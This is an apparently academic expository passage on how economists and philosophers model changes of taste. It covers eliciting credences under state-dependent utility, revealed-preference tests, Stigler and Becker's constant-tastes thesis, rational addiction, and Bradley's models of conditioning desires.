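We could ask the factory bettor how likely the factory is to stay open. If she says 50 per cent but bets as though it were 80, her utilities probably differ between the states. Some investor surveys collect this kind of evidence by recording beliefs and risk attitudes together. However, she loses nothing by answering a survey carelessly, and economists want to know the beliefs she is ready to act on.

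They therefore often pay people for accuracy. A common method, the quadratic scoring rule, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared error of the stated probability. Someone who cares only about expected money does best by stating her real credence. Tsakas shows that this fails when money is worth more in one state. If the bettor's credence is 0.5 and her multipliers are 1.6 and 0.4, the same penalty matters four times as much to her when the factory stays open. Her best answer is then 0.8, which again mixes her credence with how much she values money in each state.

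Lotteries with known odds have a similar weakness. An experimenter could look for the lottery that the bettor values as much as a ticket paying £10 if the factory stays open. An 80 per cent chance of £10 matches the ticket on both readings. On the second, £10 from the lottery is worth 16 to her if the factory stays open and 4 if it closes. She thinks these outcomes are equally likely, so the £10 is worth 10 on average, and an 80 per cent chance of it is worth 8, the same as the ticket.

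Lotteries with known odds can still reveal many changes of taste. When the university applicant came to dread rejection more, the chance of acceptance she required rose from one third to three sevenths. Offering her lotteries between acceptance and rejection at stated odds would reveal this change, whatever she believed about her real chances. Such lotteries would not reveal the factory bettor's change of taste, because the values of all her prizes in a given state rise or fall together.

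Choices under certainty fail for the same reason. Once everyone knows the factory has stayed open, an experimenter could ask her to choose among several prizes, which would expose a reversal like that of the husband who gave up worldly goods. But multiplying every utility by 1.6 changes neither her ranking of the prizes nor the risks she would take to get a better one. Baccelli concludes that bets identify most of what decision theorists want to know about desires, at least in states the agent treats as possible, but leave beliefs almost entirely open. Even a choice between two things on a table depends on a belief about what they are. Daniel Hausman points out in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that someone who prefers *x* to *y* may still choose *y* if she doesn't realise *x* is on offer.

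Drèze proposed studying agents who can influence which state occurs. If the bettor will receive £10 whether the factory stays open or closes, and money is worth the same to her either way, the money gives her no reason to try to affect which happens. If money is worth 1.6 times as much to her in one state and 0.4 times as much in the other, she has some reason to try to bring about the first, and doubling the sum gives her more reason. The method works only if the agent has some influence, and Mr Smith has none over his wife's operation. Influence can also distort the bets, since an archer who stands to win $100 by missing a target may miss on purpose.

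Edi Karni and David Schmeidler ask instead about imaginary lotteries. An experimenter might ask the bettor to suppose that the factory has an even chance of staying open and to compare two lotteries, one that pays £10 only if it stays open and one that pays £10 only if it closes. Her own credences are irrelevant because the probabilities are given. She will be indifferent if her utilities are the same in both states, and will prefer the first lottery if her utilities are 1.6 times what they were in the state where the factory stays open and 0.4 times what they were in the state where it closes. In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), Karni and Schmeidler require her rankings within each state to agree with those she reveals in ordinary choices, and derive a single set of credences for the states that matter to her choices. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane similarly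 let an agent compare lotteries across states.

But nobody can offer her these lotteries. More generally, the method requires her to compare a prize received while holding one set of beliefs with a prize received while holding another, a choice nobody ever faces. Baccelli accepts this limitation, arguing that any complete solution must use preferences that choices don't reveal. The answers can also depend on the method. In *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, Karni and Philippe Mongin show that an earlier version relied on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so did not guarantee unique credences. A version that does guarantee them can give different credences from the classic method, even when the agent's preferences look state-independent.

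Tsakas's solution returns to real bets but adds a second uncertainty. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial and has a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he received. Bets on the drug that take effect only if he recovers, and others that take effect only if he doesn't, will therefore reveal her conditional credences. Suppose these are 0.8 that he received the drug if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. Her credence in recovery, *r*, must then satisfy

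0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5,

so *r* is 0.25. The probability that he recovers after taking the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and since half the patients take the placebo, her credence in recovery without the drug is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1.

This calculation assumes that she does not care about the drug for its own sake, accepts the 50 per cent figure and treats the placebo as uninformative about his health. Tsakas acknowledges that ordinary choice data cannot confirm any of these assumptions. He compares them to the assumptions econometricians make when they use an instrumental variable, a third variable that helps isolate a cause. The researcher still needs the assumptions but can look for a case in which they are easy to believe.

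### A test for constant tastes

Economists who study shopping often avoid the problem by assuming consumers know what they are buying. They can then ask whether one unchanging ranking of goods could explain all of a person's purchases. Suppose someone buys only tea and coffee and spends £10 in each of two years.

| | Prices | Purchases | Cost at year 1 prices | Cost at year 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
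| Year 1 | Tea £1, coffee £2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | £10 | £8 |
| Year 2 | Tea £2, coffee £1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | £8 | £10 |

She chose the first bundle in year 1 and the second in year 2, though each time she could have bought the other one and had £2 left over. If she always prefers having more of something, no fixed ranking of the bundles explains both choices.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference extends this reasoning to any number of goods and periods. At the prices of period *t*, *p*ₜ, the bundle bought in period *s*, *q*ₛ, would cost *p*ₜ·*q*ₛ. A consumer directly reveals a preference for *q*ₜ over *q*ₛ if she bought *q*ₜ when *q*ₛ cost no more, that is, if *p*ₜ·*q*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ·*q*ₛ. She reveals it indirectly if a chain of directly revealed preferences leads from *q*ₜ to *q*ₛ. The axiom requires that if she reveals a preference for *q*ₜ over *q*ₛ either way, she never bought *q*ₛ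 when *q*ₜ was strictly cheaper.

According to a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function, the same in every period, would have led to all the purchases. ("Well-behaved" means roughly that the consumer can always be made better off and that extra units of a good do not become more and more valuable to her.) An equivalent condition is that we can find a utility *v*ₜ for each bundle and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra pound in that period, such that

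*v*ₛ ≤ *v*ₜ + λₜ(*p*ₜ·*q*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*q*ₜ)

for every pair of periods. In the tea and coffee example, this would require *v*₂ to be at most *v*₁ − 2λ₁ and *v*₁ to be at most *v*₂ − 2λ₂. Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, so there are no such numbers.

Passing the test shows only that constant tastes could have produced the purchases, not that tastes were constant. Suppose the consumer had £20 to spend in year 2 and bought 8 tea and 4 coffee. The proportions are the same as before, but this bundle would have cost £16 in year 1, when she had only £10. We therefore cannot infer from her first choice how she ranks it, and she passes. Rising incomes often hide changes of taste in this way. A change of taste can also go unnoticed if it shifts purchases in the same direction as prices do. A smoker who loses interest in tobacco just as it becomes more expensive may buy the same amounts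 as a smoker with constant tastes who is responding to the price.

### The smallest change that would explain the data

When consumers fail the test, we can ask how much their tastes must have changed. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, answer this for tobacco in Britain. They give each consumer a utility function with a permanent part and a part that can change:

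*u*ₜ(*q*) = *v*(*q*) + αₜ × (quantity of tobacco).

A fall in α means that each unit of tobacco adds less utility. A computer searches for the values of α that satisfy an extended version of Afriat's inequalities and have the smallest sum of squares. Dividing α by the utility of an extra £1 gives the change in willingness to pay for tobacco.

If only the tea and coffee drinker's taste for coffee changed, her willingness to pay for it must have fallen by more than £1 a unit. She acted as if coffee cost more than £2 in year 2. At £2.01, for example, the first bundle would have cost £12.04 and the second £12.02, so choosing the second would not have revealed that she preferred it to the first.

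Adams and colleagues prove that letting tastes change for only one good is enough to explain *any* finite record of purchases, as long as the consumer buys a different amount of that good in every period. So if an economist can invoke a change of taste whenever it is convenient, no such record can prove her wrong. That is a good reason to look for the smallest change that would explain the purchases, although the real change may have been larger.

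The data come from the UK Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of about 7,000 households a year. Adams and colleagues used every second year from 1980 to 2000, partly to reduce the influence of habit, and studied people who were between 25 and 35 in 1980. They compared two groups, people who had left school by the minimum age of 15 and people who had stayed on. The survey sampled new households each year, so the researchers could not follow individuals. Instead they followed the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of the share of spending that went on tobacco in each group, which they called light, moderate and heavy smokers. This method assumes that changes of taste did not alter people's ranking within their group. To prevent rising incomes from hiding changes of taste, they estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money to afford its previous bundle at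 the new prices.

Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods over these two decades, but the price rise alone could not explain the behaviour of any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, the shift in taste away from tobacco needed to explain their behaviour was significantly larger for the more educated. Among heavy smokers, the difference between the education groups was not statistically significant, and in several years no detectable change of taste was needed to explain the behaviour of the less educated. When Adams and colleagues took drinking into account, the education difference remained significant only for moderate smokers who drank little. The tastes of heavy smokers who also drank heavily hardly changed, whatever their education.

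Part of what these estimates count as taste may be belief. Far more people knew in 1996 than in 1984 that smoking causes heart disease. Adams and colleagues give inconsistent figures for 1984, about 26 per cent of the whole sample in one place and 40 to 45 per cent of the two education groups in another, but the rise was large by either figure. By 1996, 83 per cent of the more educated and 72 per cent of the less educated recognised the link, and the gap between the groups had roughly doubled. Adams and colleagues see this as a sign that information may have changed tastes for tobacco, and leave a formal test to later work. But someone who gave up smoking only because she learned that it might damage her heart may enjoy cigarettes and value her health as much as before. Her fundamental preferences would then be unchanged, yet the method would count her as having lost her taste for tobacco.

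## Stigler and Becker's case for constant tastes

When Adams and colleagues could not fully explain smokers' spending by prices and incomes, they attributed the rest to changes in taste. Stigler and Becker would think they gave up too early. Their 1977 paper advises economists to assume that tastes never change and to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes instead. They apply this advice where it looks least promising, to people who learn to love music, become addicted to heroin or follow fashions.

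### Where an explanation stops

The paper's title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, is a Latin proverb meaning that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take it to mean that argument is useless once a disagreement comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker suggest another reading, in which nobody argues about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

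On the usual reading, an economist who traces a change in behaviour to a change in taste has finished and leaves the rest to psychologists, as in Friedman's division of labour. On the other reading, the economist can never hand the problem over. If young people take up new customs faster than their parents, the economist can't just say that the young have different tastes, but has to ask why they give up less by changing.

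Becker had already given a reason for this rule in a 1973 paper with Robert Michael. As Jacobs reports, they argued that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form, so one could account for any observation by saying that tastes had changed, without explaining why.

Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot prove their thesis directly, because it is "an assertion about the world, not a proposition in logic". They also concede that it is easy to list facts it does not yet explain, such as inflation or the rarity of polygynous families in modern societies. They think economists should choose whichever of the two approaches produces more useful results. So they take four kinds of behaviour often cited as evidence of changing tastes (addiction, habit, responses to advertising, and fashion) and try to show that constant tastes explain each better.

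### Making commodities at home

Their main tool is a theory of consumption in which a household gets no utility directly from what it buys. It combines its purchases with its own time and skill to make what Stigler and Becker call commodities, such as the appreciation of music, and only commodities give utility:

U = U(Z₁, ..., Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skill, other inputs).

These commodities have no market price, but making them has a cost, which economists call a shadow price. Suppose a woman who could earn £10 an hour spends an hour cooking dinner at home with £4 of ingredients. The dinner's shadow price is £14. If her wage doubles, the shadow price rises to £24, and she may eat out more often even though food prices and her taste for home cooking haven't changed. Stigler and Becker keep the utility function U the same for everyone at all times, so anything that looks like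 a change of taste must come from changes in incomes, prices or the production functions f.

Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and he treated this as a change in the man himself. Stigler and Becker describe it as a gain in skill. Appreciation M depends on hours of listening and on skill S, and skill depends on past appreciation and on education E:

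M = M(hours, S), with Sₜ = h(Mₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₂, ..., Eₜ).

Suppose a listener's appreciation of music, M, is her skill multiplied by her hours of listening. An hour is worth £10 to her, and her weekly utility is 40√M + Z, where Z is the value in pounds of everything else she consumes. She listens until the utility of another unit of appreciation, 20 ÷ √M, equals its shadow price. As a beginner she has a skill of 1, so a unit takes an hour and costs £10. She chooses 4 units, which take 4 hours. Some years later her skill is 2, so a unit takes half an hour and costs £5. She now chooses 16 units, which take 8 hours, so she listens twice as much as before even though her utility function is the same.

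This calculation leaves out one benefit of listening, which is that it builds skill and so saves time later. Stigler and Becker subtract the value of that saving, A, from the cost:

shadow price = (wage ÷ appreciation from one more hour) − A.

If A is £2 for the beginner, a unit costs her only £8, so she listens for 6¼ hours instead of 4, partly as an investment. A shrinks towards zero as she has fewer years left to use the skill. Stigler and Becker therefore suggest that addiction to music may be stronger in younger people.

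Listening time need not rise with skill. If halving the price raised the listener's consumption only from 4 units to 5.7, she would need just 2.8 hours, so she would get more out of music in less time. Her hours rise only if her demand is elastic, meaning that a given percentage fall in price raises the quantity she wants by a larger percentage.

With heroin, the effects are reversed. The commodity is euphoria, and experiencing it reduces the user's capacity to produce more, so its shadow price rises and she consumes less of it. Whether she also takes less heroin depends on how strongly she responds to that price. In the table, a dose costs £10, past use has halved the regular user's capacity, and doubling the price of euphoria cuts her demand for it by only 29 per cent.

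| | Shadow price of a unit | Units consumed | Hours or doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner at music | £10 | 4 | 4 hours |
| Experienced listener | £5 | 16 | 8 hours |
| New heroin user | £10 | 4 | 4 doses |
| Regular heroin user | £20 | 2.8 | 5.7 doses |

If the heroin user's demand were as elastic as the listener's, she would cut back to one unit of euphoria and two doses of heroin. Stigler and Becker conclude that people take more and more heroin because their demand for euphoria is insensitive to price, whereas the usual explanation is that addiction makes them insensitive to price.

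A person who foresees the damage weighs it against the euphoria from the start, and so may never begin. Stigler and Becker hold that if she begins with accurate expectations, she is better off than if someone had prevented her. They also expect that taxing harmful addictive goods or imprisoning dealers would mainly take resources from addicts and only slightly reduce how much they use.

### Habit, advertising and fashion

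Stigler and Becker explain habit as a way to avoid the cost of making decisions. Suppose a shopper buys one item a week for £10, comparing shops takes time worth £4 to her, and the price she pays rises by 5 per cent a week until she compares again. By their formula, she does best to compare shops once every √(2 × 4 ÷ (0.05 × 10)) = 4 purchases. In between, she returns to the same shop, which looks like loyalty. They explain attachment to tradition similarly. Older people have invested more in the knowledge and skills that suited the old way of life, and they have fewer years left to profit from learning new ones.

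John Kenneth Galbraith thought advertising's central function was to create desires. Stigler and Becker reply that what a consumer gets from a good depends partly on what she knows, or thinks she knows, about it. Suppose a campaign persuades her that one £100 necklace brings as much prestige as she had thought two would. The price of prestige then falls from £100 to £50 a unit, and she may buy the necklace although she cares about prestige no more than before. The campaign would have the same effect if its message were false. Stigler and Becker thus explain her purchase by a change of belief instead of a change of taste, as one might also do for the smokers who learned about heart disease.

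Stigler and Becker insist that their account leads to different predictions from conventional theory, and so is more than a change of language. In conventional theory, a firm in a perfectly competitive market has no reason to advertise. On their account, the jeweller does have a reason, because she also competes with the makers of expensive furs and large cars to supply prestige. The more competitive the market for prestige is, the stronger her reason to advertise, provided that competition does not make it harder for her to set her product apart.

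Stigler and Becker treat social distinction as the commodity people seek through fashion. A person's distinction, R, is the sum of what her social environment gives her, D, and what she contributes herself, h (R = D + h). Distinction is largely relative, so D falls when her neighbours adopt a new style. If D falls from 6 to 4, she might buy new clothes to raise h from 4 to 5 and still end with 9 instead of 10. Stigler and Becker use this to explain why people feel forced to follow fashions, and why fashion would matter more in rich countries than in poor ones even if tastes were the same. They also expect fashion in visible goods with short lives, such as clothes, but not in car pistons. Their account does not predict which style will come in next, and they call their comments on fashion tentative.

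### From music to rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) developed the account of addiction into a full mathematical theory. A person's utility at any moment depends on an addictive good *c*, other goods *y* and a stock of "consumption capital" *S*, which grows with past consumption and depreciates over time. *S* enters the utility function directly, whereas in the 1977 paper it affected utility only by changing what the household could produce.

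For someone with a harmful addiction, a large stock of past consumption makes another unit of the good more valuable now, but it also raises the good's full price, which is the market price plus the value of the future harm. Becker and Murphy call her potentially addicted if the first effect is stronger, so that consuming more today leads her to consume more later. The second effect is weaker in people who care less about the future, which makes them more prone to harmful addictions.

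Strong addiction can create a threshold. Suppose the stock wears away at a rate of 50% a year, and someone with a stock of S consumes 0.6S − 1 units a year. With a stock of 10, she consumes 5 units and loses 5, so her stock stays constant. With a stock of 12, she consumes 6.2 and loses 6, so her stock and consumption keep growing. With a stock of 8, she consumes 3.8 and loses 4, so both fall and she moves towards giving up. Becker and Murphy use such thresholds to explain why many people don't smoke at all while relatively few smoke only a little, how a temporary shock such as a divorce could start a lasting addiction, and why people end strong addictions by stopping abruptly.

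Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction is less strict about tastes than Stigler and Becker's. Stigler and Becker had said that the assumption of stable preferences, applied consistently, implies no preference for the present over the future. Becker and Murphy allow people to discount the future at any rate, and they use differences in that rate to explain why one person becomes addicted and another doesn't. They keep each person's preferences constant over time but no longer assume that everyone has the same ones.

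In *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), Becker applied the same device much more widely. His extended utility function includes goods and two kinds of capital. Personal capital covers a person's own past consumption and other experiences, and social capital covers the influence of what other people have done. Becker accepted that a person's ranking of ordinary goods changes as her capital changes, but he held that her ranking of combinations of goods and capital stays the same. This protects constancy, but most people use "taste" to mean a ranking of ordinary goods.

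### Tests on cigarettes and milk

A smoker who looks ahead will cut down before an expected price rise, because smoking now would strengthen a habit that she will soon have to pay more for. A smoker who does not look ahead will wait until the price goes up. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, estimated that a permanent price rise of 10 per cent reduces smoking by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. A rise that lasts for one period reduces smoking by about 0.7 per cent in the period before it, 3 per cent in that period and 1.5 per cent in the next. In the published version, Becker and colleagues (1994) point out that, because smoking falls further in the long run, a tax increase will raise considerably less revenue then than at first.

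Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people took less account of the future, and that more addicted smokers responded more to price in the long run. In Stigler and Becker's 1977 model, by contrast, people strongly addicted to a harmful good respond weakly to price. That model and the rational addiction model Chaloupka used both assume constant tastes, so his price result can be evidence against one of them without being evidence against that assumption.

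Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the standard test to national data and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive. The test relates this year's consumption to last year's and next year's. A positive link with next year's is supposed to show foresight. But people buy similar amounts of milk every year, so the link will appear whether or not anyone plans ahead. In simulations, they found that the test was likely to give false positives whenever consumption was this persistent, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was related to demand.

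Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, replied that the theory can be tested using next year's price instead of next year's consumption. In the same Canadian data, they found that expected prices had a clear effect on cigarette consumption (estimate −0.140, standard error 0.015) but no significant effect on consumption of milk, eggs or oranges. This removes the embarrassing result, but the estimate for milk was larger in magnitude than the one for cigarettes and imprecise (0.285, standard error 0.169). It is therefore weak evidence that milk consumers lack foresight.

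*Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Kőszegi, 2001) offers better evidence. Gruber and Kőszegi found the earlier results "very fragile" and looked instead at tax increases that American states had passed but not yet put into effect. Monthly cigarette consumption fell after such announcements. They also built a version of the theory in which smokers are forward-looking but inconsistent, planning to be patient later and then failing to be. As Dragone and Raggi explain, data of this kind cannot sharply distinguish that version from Becker and Murphy's.

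These tests are about foresight, which a smoker can have whether or not her tastes are constant. If she knew that each cigarette would increase her taste for the next, she would also cut down before a tax rise. Jacobs cites Spinnewyn's 1981 proof that the Stigler–Becker approach is equivalent to a model in which consumers form habits and anticipate them. Dragone and Raggi introduce Becker and Murphy's theory as one in which past choices affect current preferences. So the cigarette data could refute the claim that smokers ignore the future, but they cannot show that smokers' tastes stay the same.

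### Whether the new description explains more

Tyler Cowen made the same point about music in 1989, in a passage that Jacobs quotes. He argues that saying music has become better at producing relaxation "does not appear radically different" from saying that the taste for music has changed. The numerical example above supports this. The listener's utility was 40√M + Z, where M was skill multiplied by hours, so it was 40√hours + Z when her skill was 1 and about 57√hours + Z once her skill reached 2. An economist who did not know about her skill would say that her taste for listening had grown by about 41 per cent, and would predict the same rise in listening, from 4 hours to 8.

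Joel Sobel added in 2005 that the modeller is free to choose the amount of human capital, the production functions and even the commodities. Jacobs concludes that the approach in its pure form is practically irrefutable, and so no better than saying that tastes can change arbitrarily. Stigler and Becker had made the same complaint about changing tastes, which they said offer "endless degrees of freedom". They claimed that their explanations are more constrained because they work through prices, and demand falls when prices rise. But a shadow price does not constrain the explanation if the economist infers it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

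A researcher could distinguish between the two descriptions by measuring skill separately. The researcher could test whether the listener recognises a theme when it returns in another key, and whether people who learn to do this in a classroom go on to listen more. If they did, the production story would have support that did not come from listening hours. If the listener's hours doubled while her skill stayed the same, a change of taste would be the better explanation.

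Critics also objected that addicts who maximise utility with stable preferences should be content. Jacobs reports that Gordon Winston, Thomas Schelling and George Akerlof saw addicts as torn between short-term and long-term interests, and took the willingness of some to enter rehabilitation as a sign of this conflict. Becker replied in 1992 that an addict may have made the best choice given what she knew, and been unlucky in how addicted she became. This explains regret, but it does not so easily explain why someone who knows exactly how the drug affects her would pay to have it put out of her reach.

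Another way to keep tastes constant is to treat every apparent change of taste as the effect of new information, as Stigler and Becker do with advertising. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, doubt that this can explain a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, or someone who gives up racist preferences after bonding with a neighbour of another race. A determined theorist could say that the businessman always had a fixed ranking of very finely described outcomes, and that the crash taught him which of them his choices would bring about.

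In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) explain what this would require. Before the crash, the businessman must have given some credence to every outcome that now matters to him, so he can't have been unaware of any of them. He would also find it hard to change back, because conditioning only rules possibilities out. To describe someone who keeps switching between two rankings, the theorist would need a vast number of extra possibilities. The theorist also couldn't account for a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he expects to want wine once he is inside. Dietrich and List conclude that this approach keeps preferences simple only by giving the agent beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large set of possibilities.

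Stigler and Becker could reply that the experienced listener has gained skill rather than information, so she need not have had any earlier credence about how a string quartet would sound to her now. But in their theory, she can only decide how much to listen today if she knows how much skill each hour will bring and what that skill will be worth over the rest of her life. Dragone and Raggi acknowledge a similar limitation in the theory of rational addiction, which assumes that people can calculate the best lifetime path of consumption and know all the consequences of what they do now.

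### A fact about people or a rule for economists

Stigler and Becker sometimes write as if constancy were a fact, as when they compare tastes to mountains. Elsewhere they say their task is to show that economists may *usefully treat* tastes as stable and similar. Near the end they call their hypothesis trivial, because it merely asserts that economists "should apply standard economic logic as extensively as possible". Their argument supports only this more modest claim about method. Like Friedman's division of labour, a policy of looking first for explanations in prices could work well even if tastes changed, since prices are usually easier to check than tastes.

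The policy's success would be evidence that tastes are constant only if constant tastes did better than a serious alternative. Stigler and Becker compare them with tastes that change capriciously, which is the weakest alternative. Jacobs thinks Michael and Becker's complaint that economists lack useful theories of preference formation is no longer defensible, since there are now several, including models of habit and of concern for status. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) considers the claim that fixed and universal tastes provide a general framework for explaining behaviour, and compares models in which only beliefs change with one in which fundamental desires may change too. If tastes can change according to a rule, an explanation that appeals to such a change need not end the inquiry.

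Assuming constant tastes is useful as a first step. Because Stigler and Becker refused to say that old people are set in their ways, they had to ask how many years someone has left to profit from learning something new, which an economist can check. But if an economist has measured the relevant prices, incomes and skills and they don't explain the behaviour, an unobserved shadow price is no better an explanation than an unobserved change of taste. The case for tastes being identical across people is weaker still, since Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation, from any discipline, of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

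Emmett (2006), in *De gustibus est disputandum*, answered Stigler and Becker by imitating the style of Frank Knight, the Chicago economist who had taught Stigler and died five years before their paper appeared. Knight had argued in 1922 that people chiefly want to acquire more and better wants, rather than to satisfy the ones they have. According to Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *Old Chicago against Static Welfare Economics*, Knight and James Buchanan thought that this urge towards better preferences, which people can describe only vaguely, is the only trait that stays the same over time and across people. Someone might start going to concerts because she hopes to come to love music. In Stigler and Becker's model, she is investing in the skill to produce something whose value to her is already fixed. On Knight's view, she may not yet know what she will come to value, and she goes partly to find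 out.

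## Rules for revising preferences

If tastes can change, there may be better and worse ways to change them. Standard expected utility theory has a formula for updating the university applicant's credences when she hears of the smaller intake, but none for updating her utilities when she comes to dread rejection more. Richard Bradley tried to supply one by extending conditioning to cover strength of desire as well as strength of belief. Sven Ove Hansson instead adapted a logic of belief change to preference rankings without numbers.

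### Belief and desire about the same propositions

Savage attached credences to states and utilities to consequences, so nothing in his theory has both. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the same propositions have both a credence and a desirability, or value as news. If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each one is:

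V(X or Y) = [V(X) × P(X) + V(Y) × P(Y)] ÷ [P(X) + P(Y)].

*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) gives the example of a man whose friend may invite him to lunch. The friend will serve either takeaway pizza, which the man likes, or home-made lasagne, which he strongly dislikes. If lunch with pizza has a desirability of 6 and a probability of 0.2, and lunch with lasagne has a desirability of −6 and a probability of 0.3, the desirability of an invitation is (6 × 0.2 − 6 × 0.3) ÷ 0.5 = −1.2. His wife then reminds him that the friend served lasagne last time, which makes him certain that it will be pizza this time. An invitation is now as desirable as lunch with pizza, so he hopes for one, though he likes each dish as much as before.

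Something already certain has a desirability of zero. Good news therefore has a positive desirability, bad news has a negative one, and the average over everything that might happen, weighted by credence, is always zero. Before the reminder, for example, the news that no invitation was coming had a desirability of 1.2, which balanced the −1.2 for the news that one was coming.

### Bradley's three models

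In his paper on Becker's thesis, Bradley compares three models of preference change. The strictest is classical conditioning, which explains every change of preference by new information and holds the agent's fundamental beliefs and desires fixed. An agent who learns A, and nothing else, adopts the credences and desirabilities that she already had on the supposition that A is true. With P and V for her old attitudes and Q and W for her new ones, her credences follow the usual rule, Q(X) = P(X | A), and her desirabilities follow a matching one:

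W(X) = V(A and X) − V(A).

Bradley's example is a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if her hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. She phones them, learns that they are serving fish, and now simply prefers white.

The rule for desirabilities subtracts V(A) because A is no longer news. In Bradley's example, the news that there will be a picnic in the sun is worth as much as learning that it will be sunny plus then learning that there will be a picnic. An agent whose values did not add up in this way could lose money. If she would pay £10 for the two together, but only £3 for the sun and then £5 for the picnic, a trader could sell her the pair for £10 and buy back the parts for £8. Bradley admits that this argument is rough, since nobody can buy and sell truths. Jeffrey and others leave out the subtraction. This doesn't change how the agent ranks things, because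 the same V(A) would be subtracted for every X. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) was still answering challenges to his account of conditional desire.

Jeffrey conditioning applies when experience changes someone's confidence without making her certain of anything. For example, she may half-hear a remark and become more confident of something, without being able to name a proposition she has learned. The model starts from a partition, a list of propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Experience changes her credence in each of these "cells". She keeps her credences conditional on each cell and combines them with her new credences in the cells to recalculate everything else. In Bradley's classification, this model allows prior beliefs to change as well as information, but still holds fundamental desires fixed.

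Generalised conditioning allows the desirabilities of the cells to change too, so it can represent a change in fundamental desires. It keeps Jeffrey's equation for credences and adds one for desirabilities:

Q(X) = the sum, over all cells Aᵢ, of P(X | Aᵢ) × Q(Aᵢ)

W(X) = the sum, over all cells Aᵢ, of [V(X and Aᵢ) + W(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] × Q(Aᵢ | X).

To use the second equation, the agent takes each way X could be true, adjusts its old desirability by the amount its cell has gained or lost, and averages the results using her new credences.

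### A change of belief and a change of taste

Suppose a lecturer will teach either advanced decision theory or introductory logic next year. As in another of Bradley's examples, she much prefers decision theory. She gives each course a credence of 0.5, and the desirability of teaching decision theory is 4, while that of teaching logic is −4. A colleague who usually teaches logic may return from leave, and she gives this a credence of 0.5 too. She cares about his return only because it affects which course she will teach. If he returns, her credence that she will teach decision theory is 0.75, so the news of his return has a desirability of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2.

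Then she overhears the head of department discussing the timetable, and her credence that she will teach decision theory rises to 0.75. Bradley holds that in such cases a change of credence alone should not affect how much she prefers one course to the other, so the gap of 8 should stay. But if the desirabilities stayed at 4 and −4, their weighted average would be 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 instead of zero. Bradley therefore subtracts 2 from each, which gives 2 and −6. He interprets the number subtracted as the amount by which the world has turned out better than she expected. Getting decision theory would now be less of a pleasant surprise, and getting logic would be a bigger disappointment. Her credence that she will teach decision theory if the colleague returns has risen to 0.9, so his return now has a desirability of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−6) = 1.2.

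Now suppose she overhears nothing, but tires of decision theory and comes to like teaching beginners. Her credences stay as they were at first, and the desirabilities of the two courses swap. Their average is still zero. The colleague's return now has a desirability of 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 4 = −2, so she hopes he stays away.

| | At first | Only credences change | Only desirabilities change |
|---|---|---|---|
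| Credence in teaching decision theory | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Desirability of decision theory | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Desirability of logic | −4 | −6 | 4 |
| Credence in decision theory if the colleague returns | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Desirability of the colleague's return | 2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Desirability of a certain truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the overheard remark had changed only her confidence, without making her certain, the colleague's return would still have been good news, because it makes the course she prefers more likely. It became bad news only because her taste changed. The new taste affected how she valued his return only through her credences. If his return had made neither course more likely, she would have been indifferent to it both before and after her taste changed.

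### How exact the rule is

Both calculations assume that the lecturer's conditional preferences are rigid, meaning that what she prefers, supposing she teaches a given course, does not change. Bradley proves that if her preferences meet this condition, satisfy Jeffrey's axioms and have no upper or lower limit, her new attitudes must come from the old ones by generalised conditioning. Given the new values for the cells, the rule determines the rest of her new attitudes, as Jeffrey's rule does for beliefs.

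Rigidity can fail when someone learns about the effects of alcohol by drinking too much, or finds out that there is a snake in the house by standing on it, because the experience may change her in ways that do not follow from the content of what she has learned. Bradley takes conditioning to describe only the rational effects of learning. But rigidity can also fail when people reason well. If you hear that someone is going to take the bus, you may infer that he knows it to be reliable, and so become less inclined to think that he will be late if he takes it. Rigidity requires that conditional credence to stay the same. Because of such cases, Bradley regards the different forms of conditioning as tools for "the art of judgement", in Jeffrey's phrase, and not as rules of inductive logic.

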